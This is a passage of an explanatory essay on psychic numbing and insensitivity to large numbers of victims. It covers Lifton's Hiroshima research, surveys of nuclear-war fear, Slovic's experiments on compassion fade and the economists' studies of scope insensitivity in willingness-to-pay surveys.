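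A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Lifton robbed the survivors of their own understanding of what had happened in order to argue for his. Some who worked with survivors disagreed. Yokoyama Teruko, a counsellor and survivor in Nagasaki, said that the Japanese translation of his book was like a bible to her, because she had no manual. Lifton later served on the committee that wrote the entry on post-traumatic stress disorder for the American Psychiatric Association's 1980 diagnostic manual.

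### From survivors to everyone else

Lifton intended from the start to study more than individual survivors. In the same essay, he described moving from the interviews to the groups that survivors formed, the city's history, and its relationship to Japan and the world (Lifton, 1970). *Death in Life* already treated everyone who lived after Hiroshima as a survivor of some kind.

In *The Broken Connection* (1979), Lifton gave a reason why people who had never seen a bomb might need to defend themselves against the thought of one. He held that people bear the knowledge of their own death partly by feeling connected to things that will outlast them, such as children, work or nature. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, so the thought of it also takes away that consolation. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with the international lawyer Richard Falk, he said that people lead a double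 life, knowing that everything around them could vanish but carrying on as though no such danger existed. He thought numbing made this possible.

Lifton thought numbing also protected Americans from guilt they would otherwise feel. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, a page of extracts, he writes that they have needed to avoid any sense of moral culpability for Hiroshima, and that this has harmed them more than they recognise. In Anders's account, by contrast, people feel no guilt because the deed is too large to produce any.

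Lifton thought the people who planned and built the weapons needed even more protection. He accepted that some professional numbing is useful, since a surgeon who felt everything the patient's family felt could not operate. Weapons designers and strategists applied the same habit to work whose purpose was mass killing, and technical vocabulary helped them discuss the dead without picturing them. Some came to depend on the weapons for safety, almost as a believer depends on a god, which Lifton called "nuclearism". Rich reported in *After 25 Years, Bomb Awaits* (1970) that the attitudes American leaders had taken to nuclear weapons during the Vietnam War particularly disturbed Lifton.

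Part of the Hiroshima explanation applies to the general public. If closing-off guards against helplessness, then citizens who could do nothing about the arms race had a motive to close off. The cases of Lifton and Leighton also show that people can go numb without having been under the bomb. But Leighton had walked through the ruins, and Lifton had listened to survivors for hours. An office worker in Ohio had done neither, and may not have felt anything strong enough to need a defence.

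The closest thing to evidence of such a feeling came from interviews by Michael Carey, a former assistant of Lifton's, with Americans who had practised hiding from atomic bombs at school in the 1950s. Some remembered terror and nightmares that had later faded. But they were adults looking back, and many childhood terrors fade without anyone suppressing them. Alvarez, who admired Lifton's account, thought the sense of disaster was "mercifully peripheral" to most people's lives, which is a simpler explanation for why they don't feel it.

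The survivors could also compare their numbness with how they had felt before August 1945. The public has no such earlier state, so it is easy to treat calm itself as a symptom, and then both calm and anxious people confirm the theory. To avoid this, Lifton's account has to predict something that plain indifference does not. Kubo's observation suggests one possible prediction, that the right reminder should release a great deal of anxiety in people who otherwise seem untroubled.

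### What the surveys of the 1980s found

By the early 1980s fear of nuclear war was back in the news, and social scientists had begun to measure it. The psychologist Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), then wrote a version for other psychologists, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). Both reviews concern how little people felt or did about nuclear war, given what they believed about it.

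People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. Together, these answers implied roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Fiske remarks that a cancer diagnosis with such odds would considerably upset most people. Yet the typical adult seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most had never written a letter, signed a petition or given money for the cause.

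When Americans in telephone surveys described their mental pictures, they talked more about ruined buildings than about people, whereas survivors talked almost entirely about human misery. The Americans' descriptions also had about twice as much abstract as concrete content. Lifton could call this numbing, but we should also expect it of people who have only read about a bombed city.

In November 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Dozens of researchers measured its effect, and their work comes close to a test of Lifton's account. Viewers found the film frightening, depressing and, in their own word, numbing, and some worried more for at least a couple of weeks. Afterwards people thought about nuclear war more often, whether or not they had watched, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film. The effect faded after several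 weeks. Studies repeatedly found no change in people's views on nuclear policy. Some people contacted antinuclear groups for information, but Congress and the White House did not receive a flood of letters.

If people had been suppressing a great deal of dread, the effect should have been larger than this. Lifton could reply that it faded quickly because the defence returned, and the surveys cannot rule that out. But people forget most of what they see on television within weeks, and this is not usually attributed to a defence mechanism.

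Helplessness explains more of the pattern. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other people less in their attitudes than in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that citizens could help to prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could survive one. They thought a war was likely but reported little worry. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a small questionnaire study, also linked its 116 participants' feelings to how probable they thought a war was and whether they thought citizens could make it less likely. The participants were, on average, better educated than the country as a whole.

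This kind of helplessness need not involve any blocked feeling. Fiske argued that if people are right that their activism would change nothing, they are not irrational to stay calm and do nothing. She also warned researchers who were worried about nuclear war against assuming that everyone shared their alarm and had suppressed it. One survey she describes found several groups of fairly untroubled people. They included "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent a war, and "altruistic fatalists", who thought that nobody could prevent one and that they should do some good in the meantime. Lifton's theory might fit the fatalists, but the romanticists simply expected things to turn out well.

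Other priorities account for much of the rest. Pollsters often ask people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examined this kind of question in connection with nuclear war. Open questions measure salience, or how readily a subject comes to mind. Someone who has just lost a job will name unemployment, but may still be very frightened of nuclear war when an interviewer brings it up.

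The wording of the question matters too. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick later found that few people named global warming or the environment as the most important problem of the day, but these were the most frequent answers when the researchers asked others for the most serious problem the world would face in future if nothing were done to stop it. Asking about the most important problem of the day may well understate concern about nuclear war, which is also a possible future event that competes with present troubles.

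Concern also rose and fell with events. Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* reports that mentions of Cuba as the most important problem jumped during the crisis of 1962 and then faded. Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* analysed some 200 polls since 1944 and found that expectations of a world war moved with the level of Cold War activity. A numb person could still expect a war, but these people were at least paying attention to the danger.

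The long lull that the historian Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy* is harder to explain by numbing. American concern about nuclear weapons declined between 1963 and 1980, although the arsenals kept growing. Boyer attributes the decline partly to the 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground, out of sight, and to the Vietnam War, which took up protesters' energy. If the threat itself had caused the numbing, the numbing should not have faded in the early 1980s, when the threat seemed worse.

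Most Americans in these surveys seem to have worried little about nuclear war from day to day because they had more pressing concerns and reasonably felt they could do little about it. Some may well have been numb in Lifton's sense, but telephone interviews are a poor way to find such people, and the therapists who reported deep nuclear fear were seeing unusual people. Fiske wanted in-depth interviews with representative samples, which nobody had yet done. Recent polls suggest that worry is not hard to elicit. In YouGov's *Most Democrats and one-third of Republicans think it's likely the U.S. will*, 46 percent of Americans expect their country to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and most worry about experiencing one themselves.

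### Bearing witness

Lifton's remedy also came from Hiroshima. He saw that some survivors began to feel again once they had found an account of the disaster that gave the deaths meaning, a process he called "formulation". Many did so by bearing witness, telling others what they had seen and campaigning against the weapons. In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), at 97, he was still discussing what survivors could teach other people about renewal.

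The Japanese sociologist Ishida Tadashi, who read Lifton closely, described a similar change from "drifting" to "resistance". He recorded survivors' life histories with the help of social workers and believed that telling their stories changed them. In a 1976 speech to counsellors, which Zwigenberg recounts, he quoted Spinoza's remark that suffering ceases to be suffering once we form a clear picture of it. But his evidence came from people who had chosen to speak, and they may have been able to talk because they had already begun to recover.

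People who were not in Hiroshima have no such memories to recover, so Lifton asked them to listen to survivors and to take in the images they themselves had kept out. Unlike survivors, who may find relief in forming a clear picture of the past, they are likely to feel worse when they clearly picture a future nuclear war. Lifton accepted this because he thought some fear of nuclear weapons was appropriate. He wanted people to share their fear with others and act on it, and he was active in the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons.

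Anders wanted people to stretch a capacity for feeling that had always been too small. Lifton thought the capacity was there but something was holding it back, so he cared less about exercises than about conditions in which people could bear to feel. If he was right, frightening people more may only make them shut down further. But if the capacity is small, removing the reason for the defence will not enlarge it. Experimenters have since tried to distinguish the two explanations by varying how much people stood to lose by feeling compassion.

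Even if people recovered their feeling as fully as Lifton hoped, most of the gap that troubled Anders would remain. The survivors who did recover it mourned parents, schoolmates and strangers they had been unable to help, but nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone came to feel grief in proportion to a hundred thousand deaths. That may not matter much for action. The activists in Fiske's review sometimes reported more worry than other people, but they differed most clearly in thinking about nuclear war for several minutes a day and believing they could do something about it.

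## Slovic: why feeling does not keep pace with numbers

Anders and Lifton disagreed about why feeling fails, but Slovic is more interested in what triggers it. A face or a name triggers feeling easily, while a quantity hardly does, so someone who would run to help one injured stranger can read that 800,000 people have died and feel almost nothing. On this view, the lack of feeling is not a psychological defense.

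In *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, Slovic wanted to explain why decent people had ignored one genocide after another. He ruled out callousness because people had cared about other victims. When a toddler called Jessica McClure fell down a well, people around the world followed the rescue for two and a half days, and private donors gave more than a billion dollars after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. But when some 800,000 people were murdered in Rwanda in a hundred days in 1994, the United Nations cut its peacekeepers there from 2,500 to 270, and its reinforcements were only just arriving when the killing ended.

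Slovic thinks affect gives information its weight in a decision, so a person can fully understand a fact and still ignore it if it arouses no feeling. Attention and mental images arouse feeling, and a statistic supplies neither. He also argues that quick feelings evolved to protect people and their small groups from dangers they could see, not to deal with mass murder on another continent. This evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the rest of the theory does not depend on it.

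Slovic and three colleagues found an example in an experiment on airport safety. Some college students read that new equipment would save 150 lives. Others read that it would save 98, 95, 90 or 85 percent of 150 lives. Every group that read a percentage supported the purchase more strongly, on average, than the group that read "150 lives", even though 85 percent of 150 is only about 128. Slovic's explanation is that 150 lives sounds good in a vague way, while 98 percent is obviously close to the best possible result. The students could make this mistake because each saw only one version, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people see the options side by side, and few would then choose to save 128 people over 150.

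The lack of response to genocide is weaker evidence for the theory than the experiments, in which every participant reads the number. By Slovic's own figures, ABC's evening news gave the killings in Darfur 18 minutes in the whole of 2004, NBC's gave them five and CBS's three. If people heard almost nothing about a massacre, that alone could explain why they did not react. Slovic also acknowledges that governments had political reasons for staying out.

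### The refugee camps

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996; published in a journal in 1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues used the term "psychophysical numbing" for people's tendency to value saving a given number of lives less when more people are at risk. In their first experiment, 54 students on an economics course played an official in a small developing country who had to compare four programmes of about the same cost. One would repair roads and another would create jobs. The other two would each bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire and save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

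Each page of the booklet set out two programmes, such as the small camp and the roads, but never the two camps together. The students marked which programme they preferred and how strongly, up to 6 points in either direction. On average they leaned slightly towards the small camp over roads or jobs (0.45), and slightly towards roads or jobs over the large camp (−0.20). The gap is modest, but it appeared even though most of the students understood that both water programmes would save the same number of people. Asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14 percent preferred the larger and 42 percent had no preference. Even the students who saw no difference between the camps had tended to favour the small one on the earlier pages, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

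A second experiment with 162 students produced a much larger effect. This time a small country could send a plane that purified enough water to keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, and the students judged each camp on its own. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send it to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent of the time. The researchers excluded the 17 percent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

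Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered two reasons other than numbness for preferring the small camp. Handing out scarce water in a huge crowd might start a riot, and people cured of cholera in a crowded camp might soon catch it again. In the first experiment, only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, but several of them gave it as a reason for helping the larger camp. If these worries had determined the ratings in the second experiment, participants should have rated the plane especially low for large camps with almost no clean water, and they did not.

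A more serious problem is that the wording of the second experiment made it easy for students to ignore the number of lives. Each page told them how much of the camp's need the plane would meet, for example that it would raise the supply from 5 to 50 percent of the need in a small camp or from 5 to 7 percent in a large one. The figure of 1,500 lives came in the introduction, and students who had forgotten it had only the percentages to judge by.

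In the third experiment, 165 students imagined chairing a foundation and said how many lives a year a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Sixty-five percent set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, 60,000 for one that killed 160,000 and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 percent gave the same answer for all three diseases, and their median was 100 lives.

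Some of the students may have reasoned sensibly that a common disease offers more room to save lives, so a foundation with little money should hold out for a better treatment. But they relied much less on percentages when they had to rank three treatments from a list that gave the deaths before and after each. One treatment saved 20,000 people out of 290,000, another 15,000 out of 160,000 and the last 10,000 out of 15,000. Sixty percent ranked them by the number of lives saved and only 16 percent by the proportion. Most people therefore seem to believe that more lives matter more, but to overlook this when they have nothing to compare a number with.

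### The curve

Slovic describes psychophysical numbing with a formula from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who found that it fitted sensations such as loudness and brightness better than Fechner's logarithm. Applied to lives, it says that the felt value of saving N people is N raised to a power between 0 and 1:

v(N) = N^β, with 0 < β < 1

If every life counted equally, β would be 1 and saving a hundred people would be worth a hundred times as much as saving one. If β is 0.5, saving a hundred is worth only ten times as much. Slovic remarks that we would hardly feel any difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. With β at 0.5, saving the 88th person adds about a twentieth as much value as saving the first.

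Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues show how such a curve could explain a preference for saving lives in small disasters. They use the value function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Cutting the deaths in a disaster from 2,000 to 1,000 then feels like a large improvement, and cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000 feels like a tiny one. If the felt loss grew with the square root of the number of deaths, the first cut would be worth about eight times as much as the second.

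If the curve is steepest near zero, people should also much prefer saving the last victims of a disaster to saving an equal number at the start. The refugee data support this only weakly. The students in the plane experiment rated late help higher, at 5.73 against 5.27, but they were no more willing to send the plane. Camp size, by contrast, changed their ratings by nearly two points. They seem to have responded mainly to the percentage of people the plane would help, and much less to how close it came to completing the relief effort.

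In an earlier study, Slovic and other colleagues asked people to judge the size of wars by their death tolls, and found an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths would seem about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "three times", but that would require an exponent of 0.5.) When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99 and the numbing practically disappeared. Since presenting the same casualties differently had this effect, the limit cannot lie simply in how much people are able to feel.

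The two curves give very different results for extinction. The death of everyone alive would feel about twice as bad as the death of a hundred thousand people on Fechner's formula, and about 37 times as bad on the power curve with an exponent of 0.32. Both figures are far smaller than the actual ratio of deaths, and both extrapolate well beyond any war that the participants judged.

Slovic's view of what the curve measures has changed. In a note to the 1996 paper, he and his co-authors distinguished psychophysical numbing, a failure to register differences in size, from Lifton's psychic numbing, calling their concept "more cognitive or perceptual". They thought Lifton's numbing helped survivors and rescuers to cope, whereas psychophysical numbing only led to worse decisions. By 2007 Slovic had made affect central to his account, and he used Lifton's term for a condition Lifton had not described,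 in which people fail to feel because nothing has moved them.

### One child, two children, eight children

Slovic thought a flattening curve still could not explain the neglect of genocide, because it implies that people react strongly to the first deaths and keep up that reaction as the toll rises. He therefore drew another curve, on which feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to decline at two and collapses at some higher number that has become "a statistic". He gave no equation for it and said only that the value people place on lives "might" follow it, so far as that value depends on feeling. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also distinguishes compassion that levels off from compassion that falls. The power curve does neither, since it never stops rising, so Slovic needed new evidence for a decline, which he found in experiments on giving.

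Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published the best known of these in 2007. They let people leaving another experiment donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Another read statistics, such as that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi, and a third read both. Slovic reports that people gave far more after reading about Rokia alone than after reading only the statistics, which raised $1.14 on average. Those who read both gave $1.43 on average, and chance could easily account for the difference between those two amounts. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story therefore removed most of the advantage it had on its own.

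The comparison between Rokia's story and the statistics is imperfect, because the researchers promised donors who read her story that their gift would change her life for the better, and earmarked the money for her. They did neither for donors who read only the statistics. But this difference can't explain why donors gave less when the researchers added statistics to her story, because those donors also read the promise and their money also went to Rokia.

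In a follow-up, some participants first described their feelings about words such as "baby", while others did a few sums. Those who had done sums gave less to Rokia, but the exercise made no difference to what people gave in response to the statistics. This fits Slovic's account, since the statistics had stirred little feeling that the sums could reduce. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that thinking harder will make people more generous to large numbers of victims.

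Psychologists call the preference for named or pictured victims the identifiable victim effect, and it may have causes other than feeling. Jenni and Loewenstein compared four explanations in 1997 and concluded that the most important was the proportion of people at risk who can be saved. An identified child is in effect a group of one, so helping her helps the whole group. If they are right, people favor Rokia for much the same reason that they favor the small refugee camp.

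Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tried to separate the number of victims from their identity. They asked people in Israel to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or eight, all of them identified. Both appeals sought 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000. People gave far more for a single child than for the eight together, and in a separate study they reported more distress about a single child. Donors to the group might have assumed that eight families would find it easier to raise the money. But when Kogut and Ritov had people choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69 percent chose the seven. As with the disease treatments, people could see that numbers mattered when they compared the options directly.

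Slovic wanted to know whether the decline started with the second child. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. In the first version, 208 students said how much of 70 kronor they would give, and the average was 37.7 for one child and 26.3 for two. In the second, 168 other students who had just earned 70 kronor could put real money in an envelope, and the averages were closer, at 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for two. This smaller difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

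In their next experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children. They gave an average of 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, so the eight children together raised about a seventh less than the one child. If this is the downward curve, it slopes very gently, and a "collapse" at thousands or millions of victims is a guess from groups no larger than eight.

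Västfjäll and colleagues also attached electrodes to the students' faces. The muscle that pulls the cheeks back in a smile was much more active when the students looked at one child than when they looked at two or eight. Activity in a muscle linked to negative feelings did not decline. It was highest for eight children, but the difference was not statistically significant. The feeling that faded was therefore a pleasant one, the warmth of helping someone. Anders was writing about horror and grief, and the experiment gives no reason to think that these faded.

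The drop in giving disappeared when the eight children were presented as one family. Another 131 students said they would give 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children and 32.1 for eight children from one family, shown together in one photograph. They offered about as much for the family as for the single child, so they still did not offer more to help more children. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people respond to a coherent unit, and suggest that a village or even a country might serve as one.

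### People out of reach

Small's donors gave less to Rokia once they knew about the millions of other hungry children. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, suspected that the children donors could not help were spoiling the satisfaction of helping Rokia. Economists call that satisfaction "warm glow" and regard it as one of the reasons people give. The large refugee camp might have had the same effect, since most of the sick people there would remain without water. The researchers named the effect pseudo-inefficacy because these donors are not in fact powerless, since the water and the money would have saved the same people whatever happened to the rest.

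In one experiment, 543 Americans saw photographs of children in need and learned which ones a donation could reach. They rated the warm glow they would expect to feel from helping on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 for helping one child shown alone, 50.8 when there was another child they could not help, and 47.1 when there were six such children. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and individual ratings differed far more than the group averages. In an earlier experiment in Sweden, 94 students would give an average of 26.5 kronor to a single child, but 20.2 when the money would go to one of two children and they did not know which.

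Västfjäll and colleagues then tested why the other children lowered the warm glow. Six plain shapes in their place did not lower it, so the cause was not merely a crowded page. Unpleasant pictures unrelated to hunger, such as a shark, lowered it about as much as the children did. The bad feeling from a picture seems to spread to whatever is next to it, whether or not the two are connected.

Unlike psychophysical numbing, pseudo-inefficacy also persisted when people compared the options directly. Students who rated several combinations in turn still expected more satisfaction from helping one child alone than from helping six children while a seventh went without. But nearly all of these experiments measured how people expected to feel, which need not determine how much they give. Someone may feel sad about the children left out and still give just as much. It is also not obviously irrational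 to feel less pleased when six children in front of you are going without help. Calling the effect an illusion makes sense only if it leads people to think their help is worth less.

Slovic's donors knew their money would reach a child, unlike the citizens in Fiske's surveys who doubted they could prevent a nuclear war.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Most of the participants in these experiments were students deciding about a few dollars or kronor. Slovic also found a test outside the laboratory. In September 2015, newspapers published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned as his family tried to cross from Turkey to the Greek island of Kos. People had been dying in the Syrian war for more than four years. According to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold in the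 days after the photographs appeared.

In a 2017 study of the response, Slovic, Västfjäll and two colleagues found that Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", as the press first spelled the boy's name, jumped at the same time, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Ebb and Flow of Empathic Response to Iconic Photographs*, people who had been unmoved by the rising death toll suddenly seemed to care much more, but this new empathy "waned rather quickly".

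The case supports Slovic's view that an image can move people in a way that a death toll cannot. In the experiment with Rokia, mentioning the many other victims reduced gifts to her. The photograph of Alan Kurdi, who was already dead, led people to give money to help strangers, which is a more useful result for campaigners. But the researchers chose a photograph that had already become famous. Every war produces many photographs of dead children that have no such effect, and the study cannot explain why this one was different.

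How much the response fades depends partly on what one measures. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* recounts that the photograph made refugees a major issue in Canada's 2015 election, and that the country then resettled some 40,000 Syrians in two years. In a survey of Canadians who had privately sponsored refugees, 83 percent said the boy's death had influenced them "very" much or "somewhat". People remember their motives imperfectly, but these sponsors had taken on a commitment that outlasted the news. *When neoliberals become activists* cites a study in which tweeting about his death was associated with expressing solidarity ten weeks later, although the people who tweeted may have been more sympathetic to begin with. A burst of feeling seems to have lasting results when people can join a lasting effort or a government is ready to act.

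### Nuclear decisions

Slovic was thinking about nuclear weapons from the beginning. The 1996 paper opens with the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but talked impersonally about a hundred million dead. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues doubted that people thinking about nuclear war could grasp the difference between 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths. They thought language made this harder, since even Lifton had called Hiroshima a "disaster", a word also used for much smaller events. They quoted the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who no more expected people to learn the meaning of nuclear war than his dog to learn to read *The Times*. But they pointed out that writers such as Lifton and John Hersey had moved their readers deeply, and left open whether being moved leads to better decisions.

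Slovic was still working on the problem in 2026, when the University of British Columbia announced a joint lecture for 20 November in which he would discuss how to communicate dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to climate change. The notice, *Decision Making and Communication Approaches to the World’s Urgent Problems* (2026), from the Institute for Resources, Environment and Sustainability, says that even articles on climate change written for the public can have "strikingly little impact".

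Most recently, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could help trigger a nuclear war without any hostile purpose of their own. They fear that such systems would amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis. Psychic numbing would then matter more because it impairs the judgement of whoever can order a launch than because it keeps citizens from protesting. Anders had a similar worry about the bomber pilot.

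An experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues suggests how this might work. They had 559 Oregon students choose between two ways of dealing with a train that was leaking poison gas. Under the safer plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, and under the riskier plan, either 150 or none would. In both plans, the two outcomes were equally likely. About half the students given this choice took the riskier plan. For another group, the researchers replaced "none" with the death of one man, a chemical engineer called John Davis, and included his picture. The riskier plan's expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5, but the share who chose it fell to 34 percent. One student wrote that a specific death "made it seem all too real".

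The students were not trained for such decisions and no lives depended on their choices, so a president might behave differently. But a president considering a nuclear strike would see estimates of the dead, without names. On the curve for war deaths, ten million would feel only about twice as bad as one million, so Slovic and Lin have reason to worry even if compassion never collapses.

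## Scope insensitivity: what surveys of willingness to pay show

Slovic's participants mostly made judgments about human lives. Economists found a similar insensitivity to scale when they tried to work out how much polluters should pay for dead birds and dirty lakes. They argued about it more fiercely than the psychologists did because large legal claims depended on the answer.

### Why economists put a price on nature

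When an oil spill closes a beach, economists can estimate the loss from what visitors used to spend on going there. But many people who will never go to Alaska would give up some money to keep its sea otters alive. Economists call this a nonuse value, and because no market records it, they ask people about it directly. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a plan to protect some part of nature and ask people how much they would pay for it, usually in taxes or higher prices. Wallmo, in *Threatened and Endangered Species Valuation*, notes that economists have valued more than forty species, mostly by this method. To get a total, economists multiply the average answer by the size of the whole population, as Regulation's *Misleading Quantification* (1994) explains. Across a hundred million households, an extra $10 in the average adds a billion dollars to the total.

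Lawyers took an interest in willingness-to-pay surveys after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. That year an American appeals court ruled that damages for spills could include nonuse values, the value people place on a resource apart from using it, if they could be measured reliably. Alaska commissioned a national survey of what households would pay to prevent another such spill, later described in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003). *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports experiments that Exxon funded to find out whether such surveys worked at all.

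According to economic theory, a household that values each bird should be willing to pay more to save more birds, though not necessarily in proportion. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds has other uses for its money and would hardly pay $8,000 to save 200,000. It may also care less about each further bird once the species is safe. But if it also answers $80 for 200,000 birds, it is hard to believe that the $80 measures what the birds are worth to it.

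### Birds, spills and lakes

One of the Exxon team had seen a newspaper report that more birds died in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The team thought the ponds would make a simple test that aroused less emotion than the spill, and Desvousges expected the method to pass.

In May and June 1991, recruiters in two shopping malls near Atlanta gave a booklet to 1,205 adults. The booklet described a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise the price of oil and most other goods. After a reminder of their income and other expenses, participants wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. A third of the booklets put the number of birds saved each year at 2,000, a third at 20,000 and a third at 200,000.

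The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median, or middle answer, was $25 in every group. Desvousges and colleagues left out 29 percent of the answers, including those of people who objected to the question and a few who offered more than a quarter of their income. The remaining answers still varied so much that the study could easily have missed a modest rise. One of their statistical models predicted averages of $81, $80 and $123, a rise that just passed a lenient test of significance. They preferred another model, which fitted the answers better and showed no significant rise, but they estimated that the differences in it would have been significant with at least twice as many participants. So although the study is famous for finding no increase, there may well have been a small one.

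A companion experiment on oil spills had 1,607 participants. Some read about response centres that would limit the damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and others about a larger plan that included the same centres and added protection against bigger spills. People offered no more for the larger plan, and those who named their own figure offered less for it on average. The form of the question also affected the answers. When the booklet proposed a payment of $1,000, 34 percent agreed to it, but only 3 percent of those who named their own figure offered that much. Desvousges later observed that this experiment had received almost no attention compared with the one on birds.

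In the 1980s, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had similarly found that Toronto residents would pay nearly as much to clean up the polluted lakes in one region of Ontario as to clean up every polluted lake in the province. Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard later found that people in four western states valued protecting all 57 wilderness areas there only 28 percent more than protecting one. In Britain, people would pay 29 percent more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries.

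### One oil-soaked bird

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that these answers express feelings rather than prices. A person who reads about the ponds probably pictures a single exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, unable to escape. The person then names a sum that matches the strength of the feeling this picture arouses. People who read 2,000 and people who read 200,000 picture much the same bird, so they offer much the same sum. Kahneman and colleagues call this judgement by prototype, in which people judge a set by its typical member and neglect the size of the set.

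To show that people use dollars to express attitudes, they compared the average response to 37 public issues, many of them environmental, on four measures. Each of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum used only one measure, such as a payment or a rating of the issue's importance. The measures ranked the issues in a similar order. The correlation between the rankings by payment and by importance was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But people with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more for the issues they thought important. The correlations show that people offer more for issues they feel strongly about, but not whether they ignore the number of birds when deciding how much to offer.

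The best support for that comes from research unrelated to money or nature. When people look back on something painful, such as a medical procedure or holding a hand in very cold water, they judge it by how bad a typical moment was and largely ignore how long it lasted. A longer episode that ends with milder pain can even seem less bad than a shorter one without that ending, although it contains more pain. If the same habit produces the flat answers about birds, it does not depend on the size of a catastrophe, as Anders's supraliminal does, because it also affects how people judge a few minutes of discomfort. The people in the mall also pictured the victim easily and vividly, though they pictured only one bird, whereas Anders thought that a city full of dead people was a mere word to us.

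### Feeling and calculation

If people neglect numbers when they judge by feeling, they should notice them when they calculate. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) test this in *Music, pandas, and muggers*. They imagine someone willing to work three hours for $30 and ask how long that person would work for $60. They think the answer depends on the method. Someone who calculates an hourly rate will say six hours, but someone who goes by feeling may find $60 only slightly more attractive than $30 and offer less than six hours.

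In the panda experiment, students imagined that a research team had found pandas in a remote part of Asia and was collecting money to save them. Some students considered one panda and others considered four. The researchers showed each panda as either an appealing photograph or a plain dot. Students who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw photographs offered about the same for either. Photographs drew larger offers than dots for one panda, but not for four.

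Hsee and Rottenstreich concluded that when people rely on feeling, value is nearly a step function of quantity. It jumps when there is something to save, then barely rises as the number grows. This is an extreme case of the power curve that Slovic used for psychophysical numbing. As the curve's exponent approaches zero, saving any number of pandas feels closer to saving one. However, the study only compared students' responses to one panda and to four, so it shows a nearly flat curve only over that small range, and no money changed hands.

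According to *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*, feelings are better for ranking things than for measuring the differences between them. This would explain the panda result without assuming that feeling is weak or quickly exhausted. Someone who feels that four pandas are better than one, but not by how much, would have to see both options before the difference affected their offer.

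### One number or two

Each participant in the bird survey saw only one of the three death tolls, a design called separate evaluation. Someone who reads that 20,000 birds die each year may well think that is a large number, and would probably think the same of 200,000. People who saw both numbers, as in joint evaluation, would notice at once that one is ten times the other.

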